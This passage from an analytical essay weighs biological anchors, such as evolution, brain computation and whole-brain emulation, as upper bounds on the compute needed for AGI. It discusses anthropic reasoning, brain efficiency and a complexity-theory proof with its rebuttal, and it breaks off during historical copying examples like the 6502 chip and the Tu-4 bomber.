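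Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence about p. Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms and have to judge how likely it is that the coin landed heads.

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but had only a 1% chance if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01) = 100/101.
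- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours possibilities with more observers. Tails creates a hundred times as many people, so it starts out a hundred times as likely as heads. Learning your room number cancels this, and the probability of heads is 1/2.

If the group is evolved intelligent beings, all of them would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet, whether it was common or rare. Under SSA, the mere fact that we evolved is therefore no evidence about p. Under SIA, there would be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us if intelligence were common than if it were rare, so our existence favours common intelligence by that factor, which almost no evidence could outweigh.

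SIA therefore keeps extremely small values of p from undermining the evolution bound. It doesn't show that the first simulated planet would succeed, because, according to Shulman and Bostrom, it still allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. SIA also has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who uses it and gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

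### Evidence from other animals and from timing

People who prefer SSA have to look for evidence that the selection effect doesn't distort. The effect guarantees that our own ancestors evolved whatever human intelligence requires, but guarantees nothing about animals outside our line of descent.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny, wormlike creature with an extremely simple nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, are also impressively intelligent. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If intelligence of this kind evolved several times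 on one planet, it is probably not extremely hard to evolve from a simple nervous system.

In slides on the same argument, Shulman lists three interpretations of this evidence. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, the hard part may be getting from a crow's or a chimpanzee's intelligence to ours, or the common ancestor may, by luck, have had a kind of brain that was unusually easy to extend. Eyes show how the third could happen. They evolved in many lines of animals, but all use light-sensitive proteins of a kind the animals' common ancestor already had.

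The absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence for the second interpretation, because the first species to become this intelligent may take over the environment before another can evolve. Humans have already driven many large animals to extinction.

Timing provides further evidence. Shulman and Bostrom use a model by Robin Hanson and the physicist Brandon Carter, in which evolution has to complete several "hard steps" in order, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where evolution completes n hard steps in time, the chance that it did so within the first fraction f of the habitable period is about fⁿ.

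About 1.1 billion of Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years are still to come, so f, the fraction already past, is 0.8. With seven hard steps, only 0.8⁷ = 21% of successful planets would have completed them as early as Earth did. With twenty, only about 1% would have. So evolution probably didn't depend on a long series of hard steps, and the model suggests that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

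However, the model limits the number of hard steps but not how hard each one was. A single step with a chance of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the timing just as well as a much easier one. Under SSA, the evidence makes many scenarios in which evolution needed extreme luck less likely, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the computation needed to reproduce evolution.

The timing of any luck also matters. If Earth was lucky in its geology or in how life began, engineers can avoid having to reproduce that luck by starting their simulation later. Cotra starts counting at the first neurons, and so assumes that engineers can supply a simple nervous system. Shulman and Bostrom think this is plausible because models of single neurons have predicted the behavior of real ones fairly well, though they add that the models may still miss something important. Nobody has a working emulation even of *C. elegans*,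 so engineers could not yet be sure that their starting point was good enough.

### Yudkowsky's exchange on soft upper bounds

Cotra's estimates for the network and genome anchors assume that the methods of 2020 could train a brain-sized network, although neither evolution nor childhood learning used those methods. Epoch AI nevertheless suggests that a forecast based on training one huge model could be a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive, because the method uses so much brute force. Karnofsky's *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* similarly defends the anchors as a way to narrow the range of dates.

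Yudkowsky's dialogue contains a dispute about exactly this point. He argues with an imaginary representative of Open Philanthropy and writes both parts, so the opponent's words are his own invention:

1. The opponent asks whether the calculation at least gives a soft upper bound on the computation needed for human-level intelligence. If it does, it can't be uninformative.
2. Yudkowsky replies that this assumes the architecture can produce human intelligence at all, which he thinks is probably false. He suspects that if developers enlarged the GPT language models to the size of a brain and trained them with existing methods, they would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.
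3. The opponent points out that Yudkowsky has also called the estimate predictably too high. If the method would work, the estimate is a soft upper bound and better methods may make AI cheaper. If the method might not work, people may need more computation than the estimate, and he can't call it predictably too high.
4. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that". He separates his claims: the biological calculation says very little about when AGI will arrive, and his own understanding of AI leads him to think that the forecast dates are too late.

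Yudkowsky's doubt that the architecture can work at all is a good objection to treating the brain-sized network as a complete solution. If training stops producing improvements, the calculated amount of computation won't be enough, and adding more won't help. The opponent's reply is also correct about the amount, because someone who is confident that AGI needs less than 10³⁵ FLOP has to agree that 10³⁵ would be enough for people who knew the right method. But Yudkowsky is confident because he expects researchers to find a better method, and the calculation provides no evidence that they will.

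His guess about GPT looks worse now than when he made it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later review, says that Cotra was right about the benefits of scale and that most challenges made to her assumptions at the time have proved wrong, although her dates are no longer plausible. This isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's guess, because developers have also changed how they train the models. Still, the benefits of scale make the brain-sized network a more credible soft upper bound than it was in 2021.

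### How knowledge lowers the computation required

Yudkowsky mainly objects that all the anchors treat the computation AI needs as something biology can reveal, when he thinks it depends on how much people know about building minds. He compares using the anchors to predicting AGI from the brain's power use of 20 watts. But he suggests that people who insist on using them could improve their estimates by taking two anchors and watching how the computation required moves between them.

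The high end is the computation done by evolution, which he puts at about 10⁴³ operations. He imagines giving the researchers of 1960 a computer with unlimited power. They knew so little about minds that a vast evolutionary tournament between programs might have been the least computationally demanding way for them to get AGI. The low end is the computation done by a single brain, which might be enough for people who knew how to build AGI directly.

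Researchers now have gradient descent, a training method that calculates which small change to each parameter would reduce a network's errors. It finds good programs with much less computation than random mutation and selection. Yudkowsky estimates that this reduced the requirement from 10⁴³ FLOP to about 10³³, which is within the range of Cotra's network estimates. If the benchmark for one brain is the 10²⁴ FLOP of a lifetime's learning, the requirement has already fallen about halfway to it on a logarithmic scale. He expects it to keep falling as people learn more, but doesn't think anyone can predict how fast.

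Neither end of his scale is a firm limit. The evolution figure has the gaps already described, and Yudkowsky is confident that people could build a mind as capable as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain puts to use. One of his reasons is that a neuron can fire at most a few hundred times a second, so the brain has to do many things at once that a fast chip could do in sequence with fewer operations. His preferred standard is an imaginary textbook from the future that explains how to build AI on a home computer from 1995.

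## What an upper bound leaves open when other methods exist

Yudkowsky's imaginary 1995 home computer is consistent with all of these upper bounds. Suppose someone proved that engineers could create a working brain emulation with 10³⁰ FLOP. The difficulty of AGI is the cost of the cheapest method that works:

difficulty = min(cost of emulation, cost of method 2, cost of method 3, …)

If we know only that brain emulation would take 10³⁰ FLOP, the minimum compute needed for AI could be 10³⁰ FLOP or anything lower. It is 10³⁰ if every other method needs more, and a billion times less if the most efficient method needs 10²¹. We could not settle this by estimating emulation more carefully, because the missing information is about the other methods.

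### Mistaking the brain's cost for a minimum

People often treat the cost of copying a brain as the least that any machine would need. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss used such a figure to argue that thinking computers were a long way off. Sandberg, who wrote his paper on energy partly in response, quotes the argument:

1. With the computers of the time, a machine with the storage and processing capability of a human mind would use more than 10 terawatts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power consumption.
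2. The brain uses about 10 watts, so computers are 10¹² times less efficient.
3. Closing that gap takes about 40 doublings in efficiency. At three years each, this is 120 years.

Some of Krauss's numbers are doubtful. Sandberg says efficiency doubles every 1.57 years, which would cut 120 years to 63. He also works out how much computation Krauss must have assumed. At an average of 25 billionths of a joule per operation, 10 terawatts would power 4 × 10²⁰ operations per second, which is more than most estimates for the brain. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵, the same computers would use 25 megawatts, or 1/400,000 of Krauss's figure.

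Krauss's conclusion would not follow even with better numbers. If copying a brain takes 10 terawatts, then 10 terawatts is enough for human-level AI. Krauss needed to show that nothing less would be enough, and evidence about the brain can't establish that. Sandberg says the energy the brain uses for computation proves only that a system that effective can exist, and that other systems might do the same mental tasks far more or far less efficiently.

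A character in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* makes a similar mistake. He suggests that general intelligence might require simulating a brain one neurotransmitter molecule at a time, which would take far more computation than estimates based on counting spikes. Yudkowsky accepts that an upload of a particular person might need that much detail, but he does not believe that general intelligence uses all those molecular movements, or that no simpler design would work.

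### How much a bound should change a forecast

A forecaster can still learn something from an upper bound. Suppose she thinks that creating AGI by the method that needs the least computation would take between 10²⁴ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP, and that every power of ten in that range is equally likely. The range covers 20 powers of ten, so each gets a probability of 5%. Her median is 10³⁴ FLOP, and she gives a 20% chance that 10²⁸ FLOP or less would be enough.

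She then learns that 10³⁸ FLOP is certainly enough. This rules out the top six powers of ten, which had a combined probability of 30%. The remaining 14 had 70%, and she scales them up so that they add to 100%:

chance of needing at most 10²⁸ = 20% ÷ 70% ≈ 29%

Her new median is 10³¹, halfway between 10²⁴ and 10³⁸ on a logarithmic scale.

Now suppose the argument for the bound is good but not certain. She already thought there was a 70% chance that 10³⁸ would be enough, and the argument raises this to 90%. Each of the 14 powers of ten below the bound now gets 90% ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4%. The cumulative probability reaches 50% after 7.8 of them, so her median is about 10³¹·⁸. The chance of needing at most 10²⁸ is 4 × 6.4% ≈ 26%.

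| What she learns | Median FLOP | Chance that 10²⁸ is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10³⁴ | 20% |
| 10⁴¹ is certainly enough | 10³²·⁵ | 24% |
| 10³⁸ is probably enough (90%) | 10³¹·⁸ | 26% |
| 10³⁸ is certainly enough | 10³¹ | 29% |
| 10³⁰ is certainly enough | 10²⁷ | 67% |

A high upper bound on the difficulty of AI has little effect on someone who already thought that much effort would probably be enough. A low bound would change her mind considerably, but low bounds are harder to establish.

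The bound doesn't tell her how to spread the probability below it. It multiplies everything down there by the same number, so if she thought 10²⁵ was as likely as 10³⁷ before, she still does. That judgement came from her prior, meaning her beliefs before she heard the argument. Two other forecasters might use the same range but have different priors. One thinks high costs are likelier, with a probability that rises steadily from zero at 10²⁴. The other thinks low costs are likelier, with a probability that falls steadily to zero at 10⁴⁴. All three then learn that 10³⁸ is certainly enough:

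| Prior | Median before | Median after | Chance that 10²⁸ is enough, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High costs likelier | 10³⁸·¹ | 10³³·⁹ | 4% | 8% |
| All equally likely | 10³⁴ | 10³¹ | 20% | 29% |
| Low costs likelier | 10²⁹·⁹ | 10²⁹·² | 36% | 40% |

The bound narrows the forecasters' disagreement, but their highest and lowest medians still differ by a factor of more than 40,000. They would need evidence about methods other than the one that produced the bound to settle the rest.

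### Reasons to expect a cheaper method

Some of that evidence comes from differences between neurons and computer chips. Because neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, neuroscientists have a "100-step rule" that whatever a brain can do in the time it takes to perceive something, it does in no more than about 100 consecutive steps. A chip can perform a billion consecutive steps in a second.

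Yudkowsky points out that a fast processor can imitate a thousand slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible, because a later step may depend on the result of an earlier one.

Doing operations in sequence can reduce the number needed. To find a name in an alphabetical list of a billion, a computer can check the middle name, discard the half of the list that can't contain the target, and repeat. This takes about 30 comparisons. A machine with time for only two rounds of simultaneous comparisons would need about 63,000, and a machine with time for only one round would have to check all billion names. If the brain uses such parallel methods because its neurons are slow, a count of its operations will overstate how many a faster machine needs.

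However, Yudkowsky doesn't estimate how much of the brain's work this applies to. Finding the edges in a picture, for example, requires much the same calculation at every point, and doing those calculations in sequence saves no work.

Chips are also more precise. Neurons are noisy, so a neural circuit that could add 16,986 and 11,398 exactly would need more synapses than a chip needs transistors. Sandberg gives the example of sorting a thousand items, which takes a computer microseconds and a person about an hour. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in that hour, several hundred trillion times the about 10,000 comparisons that merge sort needs.

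Sandberg thinks someone could probably wire a few neurons together to sort quickly. People sort slowly because they have to represent each item in a much more elaborate way and take about a second per action. Artificial networks can also directly carry out some useful calculations, such as inverting a large matrix, that a brain could only approximate because each of its neurons has access only to local information.

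Brains are unsurprisingly bad at sorting lists, since evolution never selected for it. They may be much closer to the minimum those tasks require when seeing or planning a movement. But AGI has to do the full range of intellectual work, and much of that, such as accounting or proving theorems, is also new in evolutionary terms.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that human intelligence is unlikely to be close to optimal because it evolved recently. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes most of the fuel cells run on, may be close to 100% efficient, but evolution has had over 1.5 billion years to improve it, and every cell's energy supply depends on it. Neurons are much younger, and the way human brains use them for general intelligence is younger still. He expects that "software" to be less than 1% as efficient as the best possible.

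He acknowledges that he could easily be wrong about how much computation the brain does. Slow changes inside cells, such as those that strengthen a synapse, might take more computation than the spikes. That would raise estimates of the brain's computation, but it wouldn't show that the brain uses the least computation possible, which is the claim he considers far-fetched.

### Whether the brain is close to physical limits

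Jacob Cannell, a writer on the forum LessWrong, disagrees that the brain is inefficient. Gietelink Oldenziel, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, describes his claims as radical. Cannell says that the brain is on the Pareto frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth, which means that no design could beat it on one of these without doing worse on another. He also says that physics sets this frontier, so engineers can't get past it with better technology. The measures of efficiency in the dispute include:

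- operations per joule of energy
- operations per cubic millimetre
- the delay in carrying out important learned tasks
- the size of the circuits for basic tasks and the number of steps they take

Yudkowsky says the brain's computation uses about half a million times as much energy as thermodynamics requires. The two sides can reach very different answers partly because the answer depends on how much computation they assume the brain does. The table divides the brain's 20 watts by various numbers of operations per second and compares the resulting energy per operation with Landauer's limit of about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, assuming each operation erases one bit.

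| Operations per second | Energy per operation (joules) | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 70 billion |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7 million |
| 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7,000 |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 |

At one end of this range, Sandberg discusses a simple neural network model in which each spike loses about one bit of information. With 10¹¹ neurons each firing about once a second, the brain would lose 10¹¹ bits per second, so it would use vastly more energy than necessary. At the other end, simulating every synapse with the Hodgkin–Huxley equations takes about 10²¹ FLOP/s. If synapses do the equivalent of that much computation, they are close to the limit, and Sandberg calls them "fairly computationally efficient". But a detailed simulation may need far more operations than the useful work it reproduces, as in Carlsmith's hurricane example.

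There is direct evidence that some parts of neurons can't get much better. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes calculations by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and his collaborators about axons, the fibres that carry spikes. An axon produces a spike when valves in its membrane, called ion channels, let charged atoms through. Heat also makes these valves open at random. A few accidental openings don't matter in a thick axon, which has many valves, but a thin axon has so few that a single one opening by accident can set off a spike.

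Axons become too noisy to use when they are only about 150 to 200 nanometres wide. The thinnest ones in the brain probably already produce about six false spikes a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100. Stiffer ion channels would open by mistake less often but take more energy to open. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but makes its signals only about 40% faster.

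The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have very different brains but the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation. If evolution repeatedly produced the same design, there may be little room to improve it.

All of this is about brains made of neurons. The biologist Heinrich Reichert explains in the same article that evolution has to work with parts that have existed for half a billion years. Engineers can start again with different ones. Daniel Kokotajlo similarly argues that the efficiency of birds is little guide to what an aeroplane needs. Laughlin himself doubts that there is any hard limit on what a brain can do and expects diminishing returns instead.

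Even if Cannell is right about energy, speed and size, this does little to establish a lower bound. If the brain is on a Pareto frontier, a machine can still beat it on one measure by doing worse on another. A data centre can use a million times as much power as a brain, so its builders can trade energy for speed. The energy needed for each operation also doesn't determine how many operations intelligence needs, since even a perfectly efficient chip does unnecessary work if its program is wasteful.

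Cannell's claim about circuits is more relevant, because if the brain carries out its basic tasks in nearly the fewest possible steps, its computation is close to the minimum for those tasks. Christiano similarly thinks the brain's methods are close to the most efficient possible for some of its most demanding work. To get a minimum for AGI from this, someone would still have to show that AGI can't avoid those tasks.

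### The comparison with 20 watts

Yudkowsky also objects to using the brain's computation as a best guess for what AI needs. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he asks whether we could predict AGI from the brain's power use:

1. A human brain runs on about 20 watts.
2. So an AGI should run on about 20 watts.
3. So AGI will arrive when people can supply a computer with 20 watts.

Nobody accepts this argument about energy, because chips use electricity and bodies use food in completely different ways. Yudkowsky says an AI would also use its computing operations so differently from a brain that the brain's total gives no reason to expect a similar total for the AI. He thinks people find the argument about computation more convincing only because they know less about how brains and future AIs compute than about how they use energy.

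The dialogue's version of Moravec defends his estimate by arguing that evolution works blindly, so if it made a general intelligence with 10¹³ operations per second, human engineers should manage with about the same. Yudkowsky replies that by this reasoning, supercomputers should already have been better at matching the vision and agility of a spider. He thinks the first AGI could use more computation than a brain or less, and that nobody has grounds to call these equally likely, so the brain's figure isn't a median either.

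This is a strong objection to an estimate, but the bound doesn't have to assume that brains and AIs use resources in the same way, because it follows from the resources needed to copy the brain itself. For example, 20 watts is a valid upper bound on power, since a machine that worked exactly like a brain and was made of the same materials would run on 20 watts. But nobody can build that machine, so the bound doesn't help anyone plan a project. A bound of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has the same weakness until somebody has the software.

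The comparison also goes too far if it implies that computation is no more informative about ability than power consumption is. Over the past decade, developers have made AI systems more capable by training them with more computation. Running the same program on a less efficient chip would have used more power without improving the system. This is good evidence that computation and ability are linked within one family of methods, but it doesn't show where a brain would fall on the curve relating them.

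### What a lower bound on intelligence would need

The lower bound for sorting covers every method that works by comparing items, including ones nobody has thought of, because it defines exactly what the task is (putting n different numbers in order) and what is counted (comparisons). A lower bound for AGI would require an exact description of what the system has to do, a definition of which methods and information its builders may use, and a proof that every such method needs at least a certain amount of resources.

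Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have such a proof. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by learning from examples. She can collect as many examples as she likes, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. The data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones from the future. Her program A can't exceed a fixed size. For a situation s that takes n bits to describe, it has to choose one of the set of human-like behaviours Bₛ slightly more often than a random guess would:

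Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours. If 5 out of 100 behaviours would be human-like, random guessing succeeds 5% of the time, and the program has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n). This margin can shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but the same limit applies to how fast her chance of success can shrink.

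Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem AI-by-Learning and argue that it is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows so fast with n that no method is practical for complicated situations. Their proof uses another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. In it, someone sees examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit. Either a small, fast program can predict the single bit perfectly, or no program of that size can do noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. The proof goes as follows:

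1. Suppose that some method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.
2. Give it examples from Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the single bits as behaviours.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat the whole process enough times to make a mistake unlikely.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect one must exist. If not, no good one exists. Either way, this solves Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
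5. That is impossible, so no method solves AI-by-Learning quickly.

Van Rooij and colleagues describe the result as a reliable lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data, because Dr. Ingenia's conditions are much better than those of real engineers. They conclude that any AI people make in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it properly.

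### The reply to van Rooij and colleagues

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap between steps 1 and 2. The paper it criticises introduces the problem with examples from human behaviour, but the proof requires the method to work on examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly. A method that fails on the artificial examples in Perfect-vs-Chance might therefore still be excellent at learning human behaviour.

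The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. But human behaviour is far from arbitrary. For instance, anyone learning to predict people's chess moves can rule out almost every pattern, because the players follow the rules.

To show that the argument is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in it with "recognising the images in ImageNet", a well-known collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the argument would also show that learning to recognise these images is intractable, yet neural networks have done it well since 2012. The argument would even apply to learning whether a picture's average brightness is above a certain level.

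He compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. SAT is hard in general but easy if each condition involves only two variables, so saying that a particular case is a case of SAT isn't enough to show that it is hard.

Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can follow any procedure, including ones whose results are impossible to learn from examples. For instance, a person could encrypt messages with a secret random key, and no program could learn to predict the output without the key. Guerzhoy answers that such cases aren't interesting unless they are relevant to ordinary thought. People have small working memories, so they write down intermediate steps when they follow a long procedure. A program can learn the procedure more easily if its training examples include those steps.

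To repair the proof, someone would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has, and would have to show that this behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. Convolutional networks learn to recognise images easily because their structure suits images, and some other structure might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to know of such a structure, and he accepts that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is feasible.

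Even if the proof were sound, it would have two further problems. It would show how the required computation grows as n increases, but not how many FLOP are needed for any particular n. For example, 1.0001ⁿ eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, but at n = 100,000 it is still only about 22,000. The proof would also apply only to builders who learn from examples of behaviour. Someone who emulates a brain starts with a scan, so the proof wouldn't apply to them, just as the limit on sorting by comparison doesn't apply to a program that sorts by counting.

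The claim that existing systems don't meet even the theorem's low standard is also hard to believe. Language models predict the next word in human writing far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem is about situations of growing complexity, so success on short texts doesn't count against it. They are right that something can be possible in principle and still be impractical. That is a reason not to assume AGI is easy, but it doesn't prove that AGI is hard.

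### How brain research could produce AI before an emulation

Without a lower bound, forecasters have to judge how likely the various methods are to work. If they treat emulation and purpose-built AI as independent, they may overestimate the chance that at least one works. If each has a 50% chance of working within some budget, that chance is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% when the two are independent, but only 50% when they always succeed or fail together.

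Emulation and brain-inspired AI would benefit from many of the same advances. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon lists three things that emulation needs: computer hardware, brain imaging, and enough computational neuroscience to interpret the images. She asks whether people could make emulation arrive before other kinds of AGI. Hardware is hard to influence, and she thinks neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck, so more research funding might help. But progress in any of the three would also speed up brain-inspired AI, and she leaves open whether it or emulation would benefit more.

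AI developers could benefit first because they don't need everything that an emulation needs. They could use the rules by which cells work and synapses change without a map of anyone's brain. If neuroscientists discovered how synapses change when a person learns, developers could build the same rule into a new network and train it from scratch. Researchers did roughly the reverse when they gave a network the wiring of a fly's visual system and trained it to detect motion, letting training fill in the properties missing from the map.

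This adds a method to the list of those that might be cheapest:

cost of partial brain research + cost of building and training a new system

Building an AI that learns through training avoids the need to map a whole human brain, but it adds the work of training, which an emulation of an educated adult wouldn't need. Nobody knows whether the mapping or the training would be harder.

Past experience suggests that neuroscience could help only modestly. The brain inspired artificial neural networks, and convolutional networks drew on studies of the visual cortex. But the transformer, the design behind current language models, came mainly from engineering. On the other hand, neuroscientists still don't know how the brain learns, so AI developers haven't yet been able to copy it.

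Shared obstacles also make the argument from emulation weaker than it first appears. Suppose that the forecaster's original 70% confidence in 10³⁸ FLOP was based on methods other than emulation. For emulation to raise it to 90%, it would have to work within that amount in two-thirds of the cases where nothing else does:

0.70 + 0.30 × 2/3 = 0.90

Her overall two-thirds confidence in emulation may be too high for the cases where every other method needs more than 10³⁸ FLOP. Other methods might need that much because intelligence depends on complicated biological details, which would also increase the computation needed to emulate a brain. If emulation would work in only a third of those cases, her confidence that 10³⁸ FLOP is enough rises to 80%. Her median is then about 10³²·⁸ FLOP, and the chance that 10²⁸ is enough is 23%.

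Progress in AI can also make emulation cheaper. Software already does much of the tracing that people used to do by hand, and Salamon mentions that a partly controlled AGI might be used to create emulations. A cost estimate that assumes human proofreaders may therefore be much too high by the time anyone tries to copy a human brain. But if AI systems can do most of the remaining research by then, developers may not need the emulation to reach AGI.

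## Cases where engineers copied a complete working system

Brain emulation is a plan to copy a working system that engineers don't fully understand. People have already done this with a computer chip, a bomber and the genome of a bacterium. These projects show what engineers need, besides a working example, before the difficulty of copying a brain can serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of AI.

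### Tracing the 6502 microprocessor

The 6502 is a processor from 1975 that ran the Apple II computer and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari 2600 game console. Its designers laid out 3,510 transistors by hand, and according to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World*, the paper designs are long gone. In 2009 three enthusiasts started a project called Visual6502 to recover the design from the chip itself. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010), in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action*, describe how they did it:

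1. They photographed the surface of the chip through a microscope, after removing its casing with hot sulfuric acid. This took 72 overlapping pictures.
2. They stripped the chip down to its bottom layer and photographed it again.
3. They traced the outline of every feature in every layer.
4. A program worked out from the overlaps between the shapes where the transistors were and what each one connected to.

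The tracing took a month. They tried to automate it, but Visual6502 (2010) explains that dirt, damage and ambiguous features caused so many errors in the software's output that correcting them was more work than tracing by hand. They made only eight errors in more than 20,000 components and caught each one as they went. Two weeks after they finished, the simulated chip started up properly.

By July 2010 they had added the Atari's video chip, and the two simulated chips together produced the pictures for *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They wrote ordinary code for the console's memory instead of tracing it.

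James and colleagues point out in slides from a talk that copying the processor required no knowledge of its instructions. It did require knowing how a transistor works and how layers of material form one. Jonas and Kording (2017) add in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* that the 6502 has only one type of transistor, whose output follows exactly from its inputs. The brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and their behaviour is partly random.

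Copying the chip took three people less than a year, while a small team had needed a few years to design it. But a much easier way to play Atari games is to work from a list of the processor's instructions and write software that carries them out directly, without representing any transistors. Such programs ran the games at full speed years before Visual6502, whose simulation was too slow for Jonas and Kording to play a game for any reasonable time. The computation needed to simulate every transistor is a valid upper bound on the computation needed to run *Space Invaders*, but it is far higher than the amount actually required.

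### Applying neuroscience to the chip

Jonas and Kording used the simulated 6502 to test the methods of neuroscience on something engineers already understand. They could record every transistor at every moment and damage any of them, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. They studied the chip while it started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

In one experiment they removed each transistor in turn and checked which of the three games still started. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. The remaining 385 each mattered to one or two games. These transistors only do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that the other games didn't depend on while starting up, but a neuroscientist might conclude that some of them are "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

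Other methods were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the last pixel drawn had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. Averaging the activity in each region of the chip produced rhythms that resembled brain waves but were only a by-product of the computation. The most successful analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals. Jonas and Kording could match some of these to the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory because they already knew the chip's design.

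Jonas and Kording conclude that even unlimited data might not be enough for neuroscientists to understand the brain. This is less of a problem for emulation, because Visual6502 had produced a working copy of the chip without understanding how it worked. They call the chip's wiring diagram the crucial first step towards simulating it reliably.

The result is more worrying if a copied brain doesn't work at first, because engineers would try these kinds of analysis to find the fault. An electrical engineer would test a faulty processor one module at a time. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows what the brain's modules are, or whether it has a hierarchy of modules at all. The experiment was narrow, though, because Jonas and Kording used mostly classic methods and only three games. They also warn against generalising from processors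 to brains.

### What accuracy costs in a game-console emulator

A video game emulator is a program that runs an old console's games on a newer computer. Many emulators imitate only the console behaviour that games depend on, so Sandberg and Bostrom would call them simulations.

The Super Nintendo (SNES) shows how much extra computing power an accurate copy can need. Its main processor ran at no more than 3.58 MHz. According to an article quoted in Slashdot's *A Quest For the Perfect SNES Emulator*, emulators ran SNES games in the 1990s on a 25 MHz computer, but accurate emulation may need up to 3 GHz. That is 120 times the clock speed, and the difference in computation is larger because newer processors do more in each cycle.

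The early emulator ZSNES ran the simulated processor over 40% too fast, so the opening animation of a *Zelda* game finished too soon. According to mGBA (2017), the website of another emulator, many players still considered ZSNES good enough. Most popular games ran well, although a few failed completely. The emulator bsnes, later renamed higan, reproduces the timing of the hardware cycle by cycle, which makes it very accurate but also very slow.

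The lead developer of bsnes had worked on the emulator for 15 years when OSnews quoted a request for help with the last big problem, the exact timing of the video chips. On near.sh, the developer explains that testing can't prove that an emulator is perfect, because a bug might affect something that no game has yet done. The claim that bsnes was 100% compatible meant only that people had tested every game sold for the console and that the developer had fixed every bug they found.

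To set an upper bound on the difficulty of AGI, a copy of a brain has to be good enough, like the SNES emulator ZSNES, rather than perfect. A copied engineer who misremembers a childhood holiday could still design a bridge. But developers of inexact emulators knew which shortcuts were safe because they could run the games and see what broke. The SNES also has a fixed list of games to test. Intellectual work has no such list, so a copied mathematician might pass a week of tests and still be unable to follow one idea for a year.

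### The Tu-4, a Soviet copy of the B-29

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings near Vladivostok, and the Soviet Union kept them. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world, and the United States had refused to supply any to the Soviets. On 22 June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to produce an exact copy within two years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) gives 19 May 1947 as the date of the copy's first flight, almost 23 months after the order.

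Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* describes how Tupolev's team copied the B-29. The team took one plane apart, kept a second on the ground for reference and let pilots fly the third. The team measured and photographed about 105,000 parts, and a thousand draftsmen made 40,000 detailed drawings. More than 900 factories and institutes took part.

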